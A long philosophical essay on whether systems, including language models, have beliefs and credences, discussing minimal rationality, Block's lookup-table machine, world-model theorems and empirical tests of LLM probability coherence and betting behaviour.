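Dennett could also answer Stich by lowering the standard, so that a system counts as rational even if it misses some consequences of its beliefs. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak makes the most direct proposal of this kind in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*. Cherniak's believer must make some of the sound inferences that would serve its desires, but need not make all of them, and must sometimes remove inconsistencies from its beliefs.

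He supported this with a calculation. Using a truth table to check 138 independent beliefs for consistency requires examining 2¹³⁸ combinations of true and false, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that examined each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than 20 billion years. Modern programs use much better methods and could often check 138 beliefs easily, so the calculation is weaker support than it seems. But people don't run such programs in their heads, and they have far more than 138 beliefs.

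Cherniak tried to make "some" less vague by ranking inferences by difficulty. A believer who misses a hard inference is like Oscar, but if a believer misses nearly all the easy ones, as Otto does, we have reason to doubt that it has the beliefs we ascribed to it.

Lewis applied the ideal to typical people, so an unusually bad reasoner is no problem for his account. The conjunction fallacy is harder to accommodate, because it was the typical response to the Linda problem. Elliott gives even Typikarl, the perfectly typical person in his model, credences that obey the axioms, on the grounds that the approximation is close enough. But if typical people make a mistake, a theory of typical people should include it, unless leaving it out makes the theory much simpler.

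Other theorists keep the axioms but give up exact numbers. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, lists the infinite precision of credences among the common worries about Bayesianism. We might instead give Mary a range of credences in rain, from 0.4 to 0.7. With her original utilities, leaving the umbrella is worth 6 at 0.4 and 3 at 0.7, while taking it is worth 5, so her attitudes don't settle what she should do. Ranges are more realistic than exact numbers, but they don't help with logical omniscience, because on the usual version the range comes from a set of probability functions that each give every logical truth a credence of 1.

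Easwaran's own proposal starts from ordinary beliefs and treats credences as a convenient summary of them. In his example, Dr. Truthlove has written a careful book and believes every claim in it, but she also believes that it contains at least one error, as all earlier books on the subject did. Her beliefs can't all be true. Suppose she gains 1 point for each true belief and loses 10 for each false one, and that exactly one of the book's 100 claims is false. She gains 99 points for the true claims and 1 for her belief that the book contains an error, and loses 10 for the false claim, for a total of 90. If she avoided inconsistency by believing nothing, she would score 0.

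If she believed both a claim and its negation, the two beliefs would together score 1 − 10 = −9 whatever the facts were. She would be sure to do better by giving up both. Easwaran calls a set of beliefs coherent, in the strong sense, if no other set would do at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. By this test, some inconsistent sets of beliefs are reasonable, so an interpreter who finds an inconsistency hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

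The effort of thinking can also count as part of the decision. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people often "satisfice", stopping at the first option that is good enough. Wilder, a computer scientist, cites satisficing and rational inattention as useful ideas that came from trying to explain apparently irrational behaviour. Mary's forecast illustrates rational inattention. If she doesn't check it, she leaves the umbrella at home, which is worth 7. If she checks, she has a 0.35 chance of hearing that it will rain and taking the umbrella, which is worth 5. Otherwise she leaves it, and her chance of a dry walk is 0.56 / 0.65, or about 0.86. Checking is therefore worth 0.35 × 5 + 0.65 × 8.6, or about 7.35, which is 0.35 more than not checking. If the trouble of checking outweighs that gain, she is right not to bother.

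Working out the consequences of one's beliefs takes effort, which explains why people settle for rough answers. But an interpreter could excuse any blunder by supposing that thinking would have taken too much effort. The explanation is therefore useful only if we can test it, for example by raising the stakes and seeing whether people think harder.

### A measure of incoherence

If believers only have to come close to the ideal, we need a way to measure how close they come. Suppose Mary has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

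One measure is the distance from her credences to the nearest coherent ones. If we plot the two credences as a point on a graph, the coherent pairs lie on a straight line, and the nearest of them is 0.6 and 0.4. Each number has to change by 0.1, so the distance is the square root of 0.1² + 0.1², or about 0.14. A coherent pair has a distance of 0, even if it is very inaccurate.

The measure reflects a real disadvantage, because Mary's credences are further from the truth than the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4 whether or not it rains. A credence's score is the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. If it rains, Mary's credences score a total of 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, and the coherent pair scores 0.32. If it stays dry, hers score 0.74 and the coherent pair scores 0.72.

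The sure loss in Ramsey and de Finetti's betting argument is another measure. If we ignore the difference between money and utility, Mary would pay almost £1.20 for two tickets that together are certain to pay £1, and so lose almost 20p. The loss doubles if the prizes do, so we should divide it by the total prize money of £2, which gives 0.1.

Different distance measures can rank people differently. Suppose Anna has credences about ten unrelated questions, and on each of them her credences in "yes" and "no" add up to 1.05. Her distance from coherence is about 0.11, which is less than Mary's. But if we add up the changes needed to make each woman coherent, Anna's total is 0.5 and Mary's is 0.2. The mathematics doesn't determine whether one large error is worse than many small ones. That may depend on whether we want to predict someone's choices or advise her.

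Using such a measure to decide whether something is a believer raises a more basic difficulty, because the calculation starts with credences, here 0.7 and 0.5. We can ask a person for their credences or infer them from bets. But if an interpreter doesn't yet know whether a system has credences, she can't find out by measuring how coherent they are. She can at most measure how well the whole interpretation fits what the system does.

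### When a departure counts as a mistake

Elliott defends the Bayesian ideal by arguing that any psychological theory gives up some realism to gain simplicity and generality. Physicists do something similar when they ignore friction at first and add it later, as they often do. The comparison is fair for prediction, because we can start with an ideal reasoner and then add a poor memory or a habit of judging probability by resemblance.

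Interpretationists use the ideal reasoner to decide whether something has any beliefs at all, so for them it matters how far, and in what ways, it departs from the ideal. Friction doesn't matter in this way to a sliding block, which is still a block however much it is slowed.

Wilder describes the extreme case, an agent so disordered that we can't infer its response to one situation from its response to another. We can't usefully describe such an agent as having beliefs. But the students who misjudged Linda made a regular error. If they were judging by resemblance, we should expect similar errors about lawyers and Republicans. This contrast fits a rule that Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett suggested in 1983, that we should judge people irrational only if we have a well-supported account of what they are doing when they depart from the norm.

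If a man shelters under a tree in the rain, we can suppose that he wants to stay dry and predict that he will probably take an umbrella if someone offers him one. If we suppose instead that he wants to get wet and irrationally stays where he is, we have no idea what he will do when offered the umbrella. So we often ascribe reasonable attitudes simply because they predict more, and we can ascribe unreasonable ones when those predict more. Predictive power can't replace charity completely, because Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed interpretation, on which Mary wants to get wet and always chooses badly, predicts exactly as well as the sensible one.

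An irrational belief can still do most of what beliefs normally do. Stich reports an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received false feedback on their performance. The experimenters then explained the deception and even showed them the instruction sheet that had set their results in advance. People who had heard they were doing well still rated their performance and ability at the task higher than those who had heard they were average. They should have dropped the belief that they had done well when they lost the evidence for it. Yet that belief explains several different answers at once, as Bennett's rule requires, whereas calling lightning "tricked" doesn't connect its path to anything else it does.

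Mistakes like these may come from a mind that is working normally. McKay and Dennett distinguish them from false beliefs, such as delusions, that arise when the system for forming beliefs breaks down. Even then, much of a person's thinking can still work normally. Someone with the delusion that he is Napoleon will probably say so, and may still know ordinary facts such as where his kitchen is.

A believer may also fail to recognise a mistake when someone points it out. In Wason's task, the experimenters uncovered the card with no circle on the right and revealed a circle on its left. Many people agreed that this card broke the rule, but still insisted that they had needed to see only the card with a circle on the left. But when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 people chose correctly. The difficulty with the circles was specific enough for psychologists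 to study, and it gave nobody a reason to doubt that people had beliefs about the cards.

Stich's standard is harder to apply to a creature that makes mistakes we could never imagine making. He may be right that we would hesitate to ascribe beliefs to it. But if its mistakes followed a pattern we could learn, and we could predict the rest of its behavior by ascribing beliefs to it, our hesitation would be poor evidence that it had no beliefs.

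## What capable behaviour shows about internal structure

Suppose a machine gave a sensible reply to whatever anyone said to it. An interpreter could credit it with a rich set of beliefs. None of its later replies would count against that interpretation, but she might still change her mind after looking inside the machine.

### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever, so the argument bears on belief too.

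Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. A large, well-funded team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which the second person's contributions make sense, perhaps because they are what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for the whole hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them.

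Block compares a machine that looks up whole conversations to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We take Jones for a genius until we learn his method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He allows that Martians who think very differently from us could be as intelligent as we are, and he excludes only certain kinds of process, such as the machine's lookup.

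If Block is right, actual and possible behaviour is not enough for belief. Dennett's 1981 criterion then looks vulnerable, since we could predict Block's machine very well by asking what Aunt Bertha believes and wants. Some philosophers still disagree with Block. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a mind, whatever internal structure supports it.

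One reply to Block is that his machine could not exist. He cites an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe could store a whole conversation, together they could store every conversation of five sentences but not every conversation of six. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out the physical limits more carefully in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). In a summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he defends behavioural tests on the grounds that a memorising machine could pass as intelligent for only a few seconds.

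Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence has to hold in imaginary cases too. A defender could add that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion in the number of things to search. But that would be a condition on what happens inside the system, and Block wanted to establish that intelligence depends on such conditions. He is right about definitions, but the reply is more useful when we are looking for evidence. No real table can hold every possible hour-long conversation, so a real machine that converses well for an hour must be doing something other than looking up its answers in a table.

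Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and moves a robot's fingers as yours would move. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, but that is much less obvious. Unlike the table, the simulation has a state corresponding to each of your brain states, and its states depend on one another as yours do.

Lewis seems to have a better answer, because his account never relied on behaviour alone. His interpreter knows how Karl is built, and Lewis identified inner states by their causal roles, as with the number in the calculator's register. A single state might cause everything Mary does about the rain, but a programmer wrote each of the machine's replies about rain separately, so deleting one would leave the others unchanged. Lewis could therefore deny that any state of the machine plays the role of a belief about rain.

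However, the simplified Bayesian version of Lewis's account that Elliott spells out doesn't support this answer. On that version, evidence must put a system into a total state with suitably updated credences, and the system must then act on them. The table machine's total state is its place in the list. Each remark moves it to a new place, where it gives the reply Aunt Bertha would give to the same remark. If she meets the two conditions in conversation, so does the machine. To exclude it, Lewis would have to require more internal structure, such as the separate states for belief and desire in Elliott's robot, Robo.

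### Success when the environment changes

Several recent theorems imply that a successful enough agent has a "world model" contained in its choices. In these theorems, the term means a set of probabilities for what will happen in various circumstances. Researchers also use it for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). The theorems measure success by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance.

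*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats an agent as a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, and would choose differently if it knew that its actions' consequences had changed. For example, a firm adjusts its prices when supply changes. The paper describes the agent's environment as a network of variables, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. The agent may observe some of the variables. It makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and the state of the environment. The investigator knows the utility function from the start.

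She then changes the environment. She can fix the value of a variable, or alter it by a rule that depends only on that variable, such as moving an object ten centimetres to the left. She can also choose among several changes at random. The agent learns what she has done but cannot practise. Richens and Everitt assume that its regret stays below a limit after every such change. They also assume that no single decision is best in every environment, since an agent could then succeed without knowing anything.

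To see how choices can reveal a causal model, suppose engineers can control the weather over Mary's town. They force the air pressure down and tell her so. Her utilities are still 5 for carrying the umbrella, 10 for a dry walk without it and 0 for a soaking. If p is the real chance of rain at low pressure, taking the umbrella is better than leaving it by

5 − 10(1 − p) = 10p − 5

and if she takes it, the engineers learn only that p is at least one half. So they try a mixture. With probability q they force the pressure down, and otherwise they prevent rain altogether, which makes the umbrella worse by 5. Its advantage is now

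q(10p − 5) − 5(1 − q) = 10pq − 5

which is zero when q is 1/(2p). If Mary starts taking her umbrella when q reaches 0.625, p must be 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

The engineers then force the pressure up and use certain rain as the alternative. If Mary's new switching point implies a 0.1 chance of rain at high pressure, they can conclude that pressure affects rain. They can recover every arrow and probability relevant to her utility by working back from its direct causes to their causes. Mary couldn't pass these tests if she knew only correlations. If she knew only that a low barometer reading usually goes with rain, she would take her umbrella even after someone had moved the needle to low by hand.

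Ramsey's method also relied on points of indifference, but it recovered Mary's credence whether or not that credence was accurate. Here, 0.8 is the actual chance of rain, and the engineers can infer it from her choices only because they assumed that she chooses well. If her choices are slightly flawed, the probabilities they recover will be slightly wrong, and they may miss weak causal links.

The theorem covers almost all environments, except finely balanced cases. For example, if a variable affects how much the outcomes vary but not their average utility, Mary's choices won't reveal it. Other limits matter more in practice. The agent's decision must not affect its utility by changing the environment, which excludes chess and most of what robots do, though Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended. The agent must also cope with every mixture of changes to every relevant variable.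 They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment with known effects. A good doctor could probably adapt to that, but not to every possible change in the workings of the body. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal network.

### Success with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action will lead from one state to another never changes. An agent is any rule that selects an action given the goal and what has happened so far. The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal,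 the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. The theorem doesn't require the agent's preferences to obey any axioms.

Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. An investigator tells it to push the door ten times and to aim either for at most r openings or for more than r. She arranges the task so that the robot's actions show which it has chosen. If r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65 percent chance of success. If r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62 percent chance. A competent robot will therefore switch to "at most r" when r reaches 7, and from this the investigator can infer that the door opens on about 7 pushes in 10.

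She can recover the other probabilities in the same way. If the true probability is P, and the agent does at least 1 − δ times as well as possible, the error in her estimate is no more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

so for a probability of 0.7 and a robot that does 90 percent as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.23 with goals of up to 10 sub-goals, and 0.07 with goals of up to 100.

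An agent's goals must have more than one step for its success to show that it has a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which only has to achieve immediate results doesn't need one. A robot that knows pushing works more often than pulling could always choose correctly, but nobody could tell from its choices how often either works.

They also tried the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

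Unlike the 2024 theorem, this one applies to agents that change their surroundings, but it recovers less causal information. If two features of the environment are correlated, the theorem may not reveal which affects the other. An agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which feature affects the other, but it may need this knowledge if someone interferes with one of them.

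Savage's theorem assigns probabilities to any agent whose preferences are coherent enough, however mistaken the agent is about the world. Richens and colleagues point out that we might even be able to assign a world model and utilities to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem instead recovers the environment's real probabilities. They also describe a variant that would recover the agent's own view of the world, if the agent does well by the standards of its own model. This variant could help us find out what a system believes, but not whether it has beliefs, because it assumes that the system has a model.

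### Bets, thresholds and memory

The 2025 theorem applies only to agents that see the whole state of the environment and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both conditions and requires a narrower range of goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes them too. It assumes only that the agent does well on average, and proves that such an agent must also have a certain kind of memory.

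Nayebi treats prediction as betting. Suppose the robot bets on whether the door will open, and the real chance is 0.8. If it always bets on the door opening, it wins 80 percent of the time. If it makes the wrong bet one time in ten, it wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the time, which is 7.5 percent less than the best possible rate. So if it falls short by no more than 7.5 percent, we know that it bets wrongly at most one time in ten. But if the real chance were 0.51, it could bet wrongly every time and fall short by only 4 percent, so we could infer very little from a good record.

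These bets show only whether the robot treats the door as more likely to open than not. It would bet the same way if the chance were 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proves that even perfect bets of this kind don't generally reveal the probabilities. To find them, an investigator can let the robot choose between a prize if the door opens and a lottery for the same prize with a known chance of winning, then raise that chance step by step. The point at which the robot switches to the lottery reveals the probability. With ten steps and an average shortfall of 1 percent, the average squared error is at most 0.0225, so the typical error is at most about 0.15.

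The result about memory concerns situations that look the same but have different histories. Suppose a robot faces a closed door, and a few minutes ago it saw someone either lock it or unlock it. The door has a 0.1 chance of opening in the first case and a 0.9 chance in the second. If the robot's memory is in the same state in both cases, it must make the same bet on whether the door will open, and it will win only half its bets on average. A robot that remembered what it saw could win 90 percent. A robot that wins much more than half its bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

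This argument applies only to distinctions that matter to the tests. If no bet depended on whether someone had locked the door, the robot could forget that fact and lose nothing. "Memory" here covers anything about the past that the robot's choices depend on, including a complete recording of everything that had happened or a position in Block's table.

Nayebi also proves that if two agents both do almost perfectly on the same tests, their memories must group past histories in the same way. This holds only if neither agent makes unnecessary distinctions, meaning ones that don't change which confident bet is right. Block's table breaks this condition because it has a separate entry for every conversation. But we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent makes such distinctions, since they don't affect what it does.

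### What the theorems give each side

Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, sees these theorems as similar in spirit to Savage's, which gives "belief" a precise meaning by starting from a standard of good decision-making. Interpretationists can use these theorems to answer the complaint that their ascriptions are only a way of talking. If a system succeeds at enough different tasks, its choices must contain information about the world. This is true even on Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed interpretation, on which Mary wants to get wet and chooses badly. Because it is true on both interpretations, we can't use the theorems to determine what she wants.

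Representationalists also require an inner state that carries and uses this information. Suppose someone wrote out a table of the robot's first choice for every goal that the investigator uses. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, with up to 50 trials per goal, the table would have roughly 50 × 5 × 20 × 20 = 100,000 entries, which would fit easily on a phone. The investigator could calculate from the table how often the door opens, but no part of it would represent that number. Changing one entry would change only one choice. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or whether it uses the model to plan.

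Such a table would be impossible if the agent had to handle any goal someone might think of. The same environment has 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences of 50 states, and far more possible choices between two of them. A network that fitted inside a computer and usually chose well would have to work out its choices from something more compact, such as estimates of how likely each step is to succeed. This is a good argument for internal representations, but it depends on a limit to the agent's size, which the theorems don't include. Researchers can test its conclusion by looking inside a network and changing what they find, as they did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

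Even an agent that used an internal model of its environment might not have credences in propositions. The model gives the probability of one state following another, or of some observation following a series of actions. Mary also has opinions about what happened yesterday, whether Paris is in France and how Anna feels. In Lewis's example, the rival interpretations of Mary's beliefs about Anna's hidden feelings all predict the same behaviour, so no theorem that starts from behaviour can show which is right. These theorems also can't recover everything Mary might think about causes. Suppose an agent knows that two medicines each cure half the patients who take them. It could choose well every time, and we still couldn't tell from its choices whether it thought a patient cured by one would have been cured by the other.

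Beliefs can also be false. If Mary is confident that low pressure brings dry weather, she will choose badly and fail the tests, and we then can't use the theorems to infer anything about her. The theorems show what a system gets right, which fits the standard of accuracy that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief-like states, but they don't establish that the system has one state it uses in the same way across topics.

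The theorems don't apply directly to chatbots, because a conversation isn't a finite environment with fixed probabilities. But they suggest a test. If a chatbot has a credence of 0.6 in rain, its advice should change at the stakes where an agent with the same goals and credence would be indifferent between the options. The same credence should also explain its other choices that depend on the rain.

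## Whether language models act on the probabilities they state

If a chatbot has a credence of 0.6 in rain, its advice should change at particular stakes. To test whether it does, a researcher first has to know that the chatbot's credence is 0.6, and she can't assume this just because the chatbot states that number.

### Three ways to measure a credence

Scientists who study language models often report how confident a model is in some claim. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways to estimate this confidence, using the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and record the number it states. She can ask whether the claim is true and look up the probability that the network gives to "true" as its next word. Or she can ask who directed the film in 100 separate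 conversations and count how often the model names Fincher. If it names him 95 times, she records a credence of about 0.95.

With the right question, a next-word probability might be evidence of a credence about the world. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, go further and use such probabilities to define a model's credence. They take the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". This total is as(p). The total for replies that dissent, such as "no" or "never", is ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

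cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose we ask a model whether it will rain in Bergen tomorrow. It gives 0.42 to "yes", 0.06 to other ways of saying yes and 0.32 to all the ways of saying no. The remaining 0.2 goes to replies like "As an AI, I cannot predict the weather". We exclude these replies, so the credence in rain is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.6. If we had used the 0.42 for "yes" alone, the probability given to non-answers would have made the model look less confident of rain.

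Keeling and Street think that formulas of this kind fail. A model can also reply "probably" or "unlikely", which expresses an attitude to the claim without simply affirming or denying it, and there is no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.7 for "yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies that comment on the model's own confidence. They want to check whether a model says "I am certain" only when its credence is high, and the check would be partly circular if such phrases helped to determine the credence. That is a good reason, but leaving these replies out can make the result misleading. If a model gave a probability of 0.9 to "probably" and 0.05 each to "yes" and "no", the formula would give it a credence of 0.5.

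Models also give different probabilities to "yes" when the same question is worded differently, as in "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" It seems arbitrary to define credence by one wording.

Counting repeated answers has its own difficulty, because the count depends on the settings of the software that picks each word. Lowering one setting, the temperature, makes the most likely words more dominant, and raising it makes them less so. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the chance of "yes" rises to 0.69 at 0.5 and falls to 0.55 at 2. Another setting discards unlikely words. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which developers trained the network, usually 1, and discarding nothing. But then the frequency of a one-word answer approaches the network's probability for that word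 as more answers are sampled, so resampling and the assent measure are not independent checks on each other.

Both record how readily a model says yes, which may not be how confident it is. A forecaster who thinks rain is 60 percent likely, and has to answer yes or no, could sensibly say yes every time, and resampling would then record a credence of 1. Keeling and Street similarly object that nobody has explained why a model's confidence should show up in the spread of its answers. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly tested models on questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could justify contradictory answers. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. If a frontier model answered questions about tomorrow's weather just as consistently, its answers would have little or no spread for resampling to measure.

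The stated number avoids this problem, since a model can output "60 percent" every time. Keeling and Street object that chance partly determines which number the software outputs. But a noisy measurement can still be evidence, and they accept that if nearly all of 100 reports fell between 93 and 97 percent, we could plausibly infer a credence of about 0.95.

It is less clear what a model's stated confidence measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. In the four models tested, none of which reasons at length before answering, reported confidence tracked that decision better than whether the answer was right. This makes it a worse guide to the truth, but it could still measure belief, since people act on false beliefs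 as readily as on true ones. It might also reflect something closer to acceptance, Bratman's term for treating a claim as settled for practical purposes.

### Which models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues' definition gives every language model credences of a sort but doesn't require them to be coherent. A model could have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and, when asked the opposite question, a credence of 0.55 that it won't. Whether this would be a fault depends, in their view, on how developers trained the model. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but Hofweber and colleagues think that a model trained only to predict text is, like a toaster, neither rational nor irrational, because no standard of rationality applies to it.

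One argument that text predictors lack beliefs starts from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. The function of a text predictor's internal states is to predict text. Even if those states represent the world, a false representation that made the text easier to predict would serve that function, so on this view the states are not beliefs. Internet text is also full of contradictions, so a network that had learned it faithfully might assign probabilities above 0.5 to both a claim and its negation and still be working as intended.

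Further training can change this. When people reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states acquire the function of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues think they can then be beliefs. The same might happen if developers trained a model on text chosen for its truth, or connected it to the world through a camera. Coherence norms then apply, because for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. This was the case for Mary's credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather.

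Developers have usually trained a chatbot both to predict text and to say what is true, so it is hard to say what an incoherent one is doing wrong. It may have incoherent beliefs, or it may be accurately predicting inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues would separate these possibilities by training a new model on text whose consistency they control. They report that in an experiment of this kind, the model's probabilities reflected how incoherent its training text was. They also concede that people can reward a model only for saying what they themselves believe to be true. An interpretationist would reject the starting point, because on that view a system has beliefs if ascribing them is the best way to make sense of what it does, regardless of what its states are for.

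Hofweber and colleagues' definition also doesn't distinguish lies from sincere answers. If a model answered contrary to its beliefs, the formula would assign it the beliefs it pretended to have. The researchers accept this and say they are defining only the beliefs a model reveals.

### Are the attributions true?

Keeling and Street defend three claims about scientists' reports of a model's confidence, one of which is that scientists generally mean these reports literally. "The model is 75 percent confident" can't just be shorthand for a next-word probability, because scientists also attribute confidence about things other than words, such as film directors. Scientists also want more than a useful warning signal. Many say they want honest models, and they point out that a model could be well calibrated, so that 80 percent of the claims it rates at 80 percent are true, merely by imitating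 a well-calibrated person. This would not worry them unless they thought the model had confidence of its own to misreport.

Keeling and Street also claim that models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They define credences as inner states that combine with desires to cause behaviour, as they do in people. The best argument for such states is that they would explain what models can do. In one experiment, a model found its way around a simulated place by typing commands such as "move left", then described the layout. It may have had degrees of confidence about where things were, or it may only have learned statistical patterns in how people write about places. Probes show that networks carry information about which claims are true, but a state could carry that information without being a belief. For example, if a network's desires were stronger for true claims than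 for false ones, a probe could read the truth from those desires. A state that separates true claims from false ones also need not come in degrees, whereas credences do.

The experiments on Othello-GPT are a partial answer. They showed that the network used its internal representation of the board to predict moves, but they didn't address degrees of confidence.

Keeling and Street claim that even if models have credences, the usual measures may not track them, in which case most published attributions could be false. This is possible but hard to assess from any one measure alone, because we have no independent reading of a model's credences to compare it with. Economists who ask people for probabilities have the same problem, and they often judge their questions by how well the answers predict what people later do.

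### Probabilities that don't add up

Before turning to decisions, one can check whether a model's stated probabilities fit together. For *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked four models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about politics and half about the weather on a randomly chosen day in England in 2025. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. Each judged the events separately and in combination, and Zhu and Griffiths put the answers into sums that the probability axioms require to equal zero. One example is

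P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(rainy or cold)

which should be zero because a day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold without being rainy.

The sums were often above zero, in a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero. Those with one extra added term were too high, and in people, those with two extra were about twice as far above zero. The larger model in each family was more coherent than the smaller one, but no model was perfectly coherent.

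Zhu and Griffiths suggest that coherent probabilities may lie behind the incoherent answers. On the theory they favour, a judge takes a few mental samples of an event and combines them with a prior expectation that pulls every answer towards 0.5. For example, underlying probabilities of 0.5 for rainy, 0.2 for cold but not rainy and 0.7 for rainy or cold are coherent, because the first two add up to the third. If the judge reports 0.8 times each number plus 0.1, the answers are 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, and the first two add up to 0.1 more than the third.

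If this theory is right, incoherent reports don't establish that a model's beliefs are incoherent. However, Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, which attributes the errors to random noise, fits the models' answers about equally well. A machine with no opinions about the weather would also produce this pattern if it answered 0.5 to every question.

Newer models still have this problem. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability. For example, if a model gives a cold front a 0.5 chance of arriving, and gives rain a 0.9 chance if it arrives and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't, its overall probability of rain should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Coherence on such questions varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions and unrelated to how long a model reasoned, and it was a sign that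 the answer was wrong.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured incoherence by the guaranteed profit someone could make from it, as in Ramsey and de Finetti's betting argument. The open model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. The guaranteed profit averaged about 21 cents per $100 staked, and was at least $1 in six cases. Rounding could account for at most half a cent. The model was therefore incoherent, but much less so than Mary, whose credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather would have led her to pay almost £1.20 for tickets certain to return £1.

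### Betting against one's own forecast

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their actions. Each model was first offered a bet on whether a fair coin would land heads, at a price that implied a probability of 0.25. Because the actual probability is 0.5, a bettor trying to maximize average winnings should stake everything on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount each time, and every model except the small Gemma 2 always chose the right side.

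Pal and colleagues then used questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence, showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79 percent of the time, and some, including the GPT models, bet on the opposite side in most cases. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of their money, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been.

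Treating the market price as new evidence, and moving part of the way towards it, could justify the models in making smaller bets, but not in betting on the other side. For example, a model that thinks an event is 70 percent likely could reasonably lower its estimate to 60 percent after seeing a market price that implies 50 percent. It should still bet on the event, because 60 is above 50.

A simpler mistake might explain some of the results. If a model thinks an event is 70 percent likely and the market price implies 80 percent, it should bet against the event, because the event is overpriced. A model that backed whichever outcome it thought more likely would choose the wrong side. The warm-up couldn't reveal this mistake, since both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. The models were also consistent across goals. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising money to maximising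 its logarithm, the directions of the models' bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.9. So the models may have had stable opinions but a poor grasp of how to bet on them.

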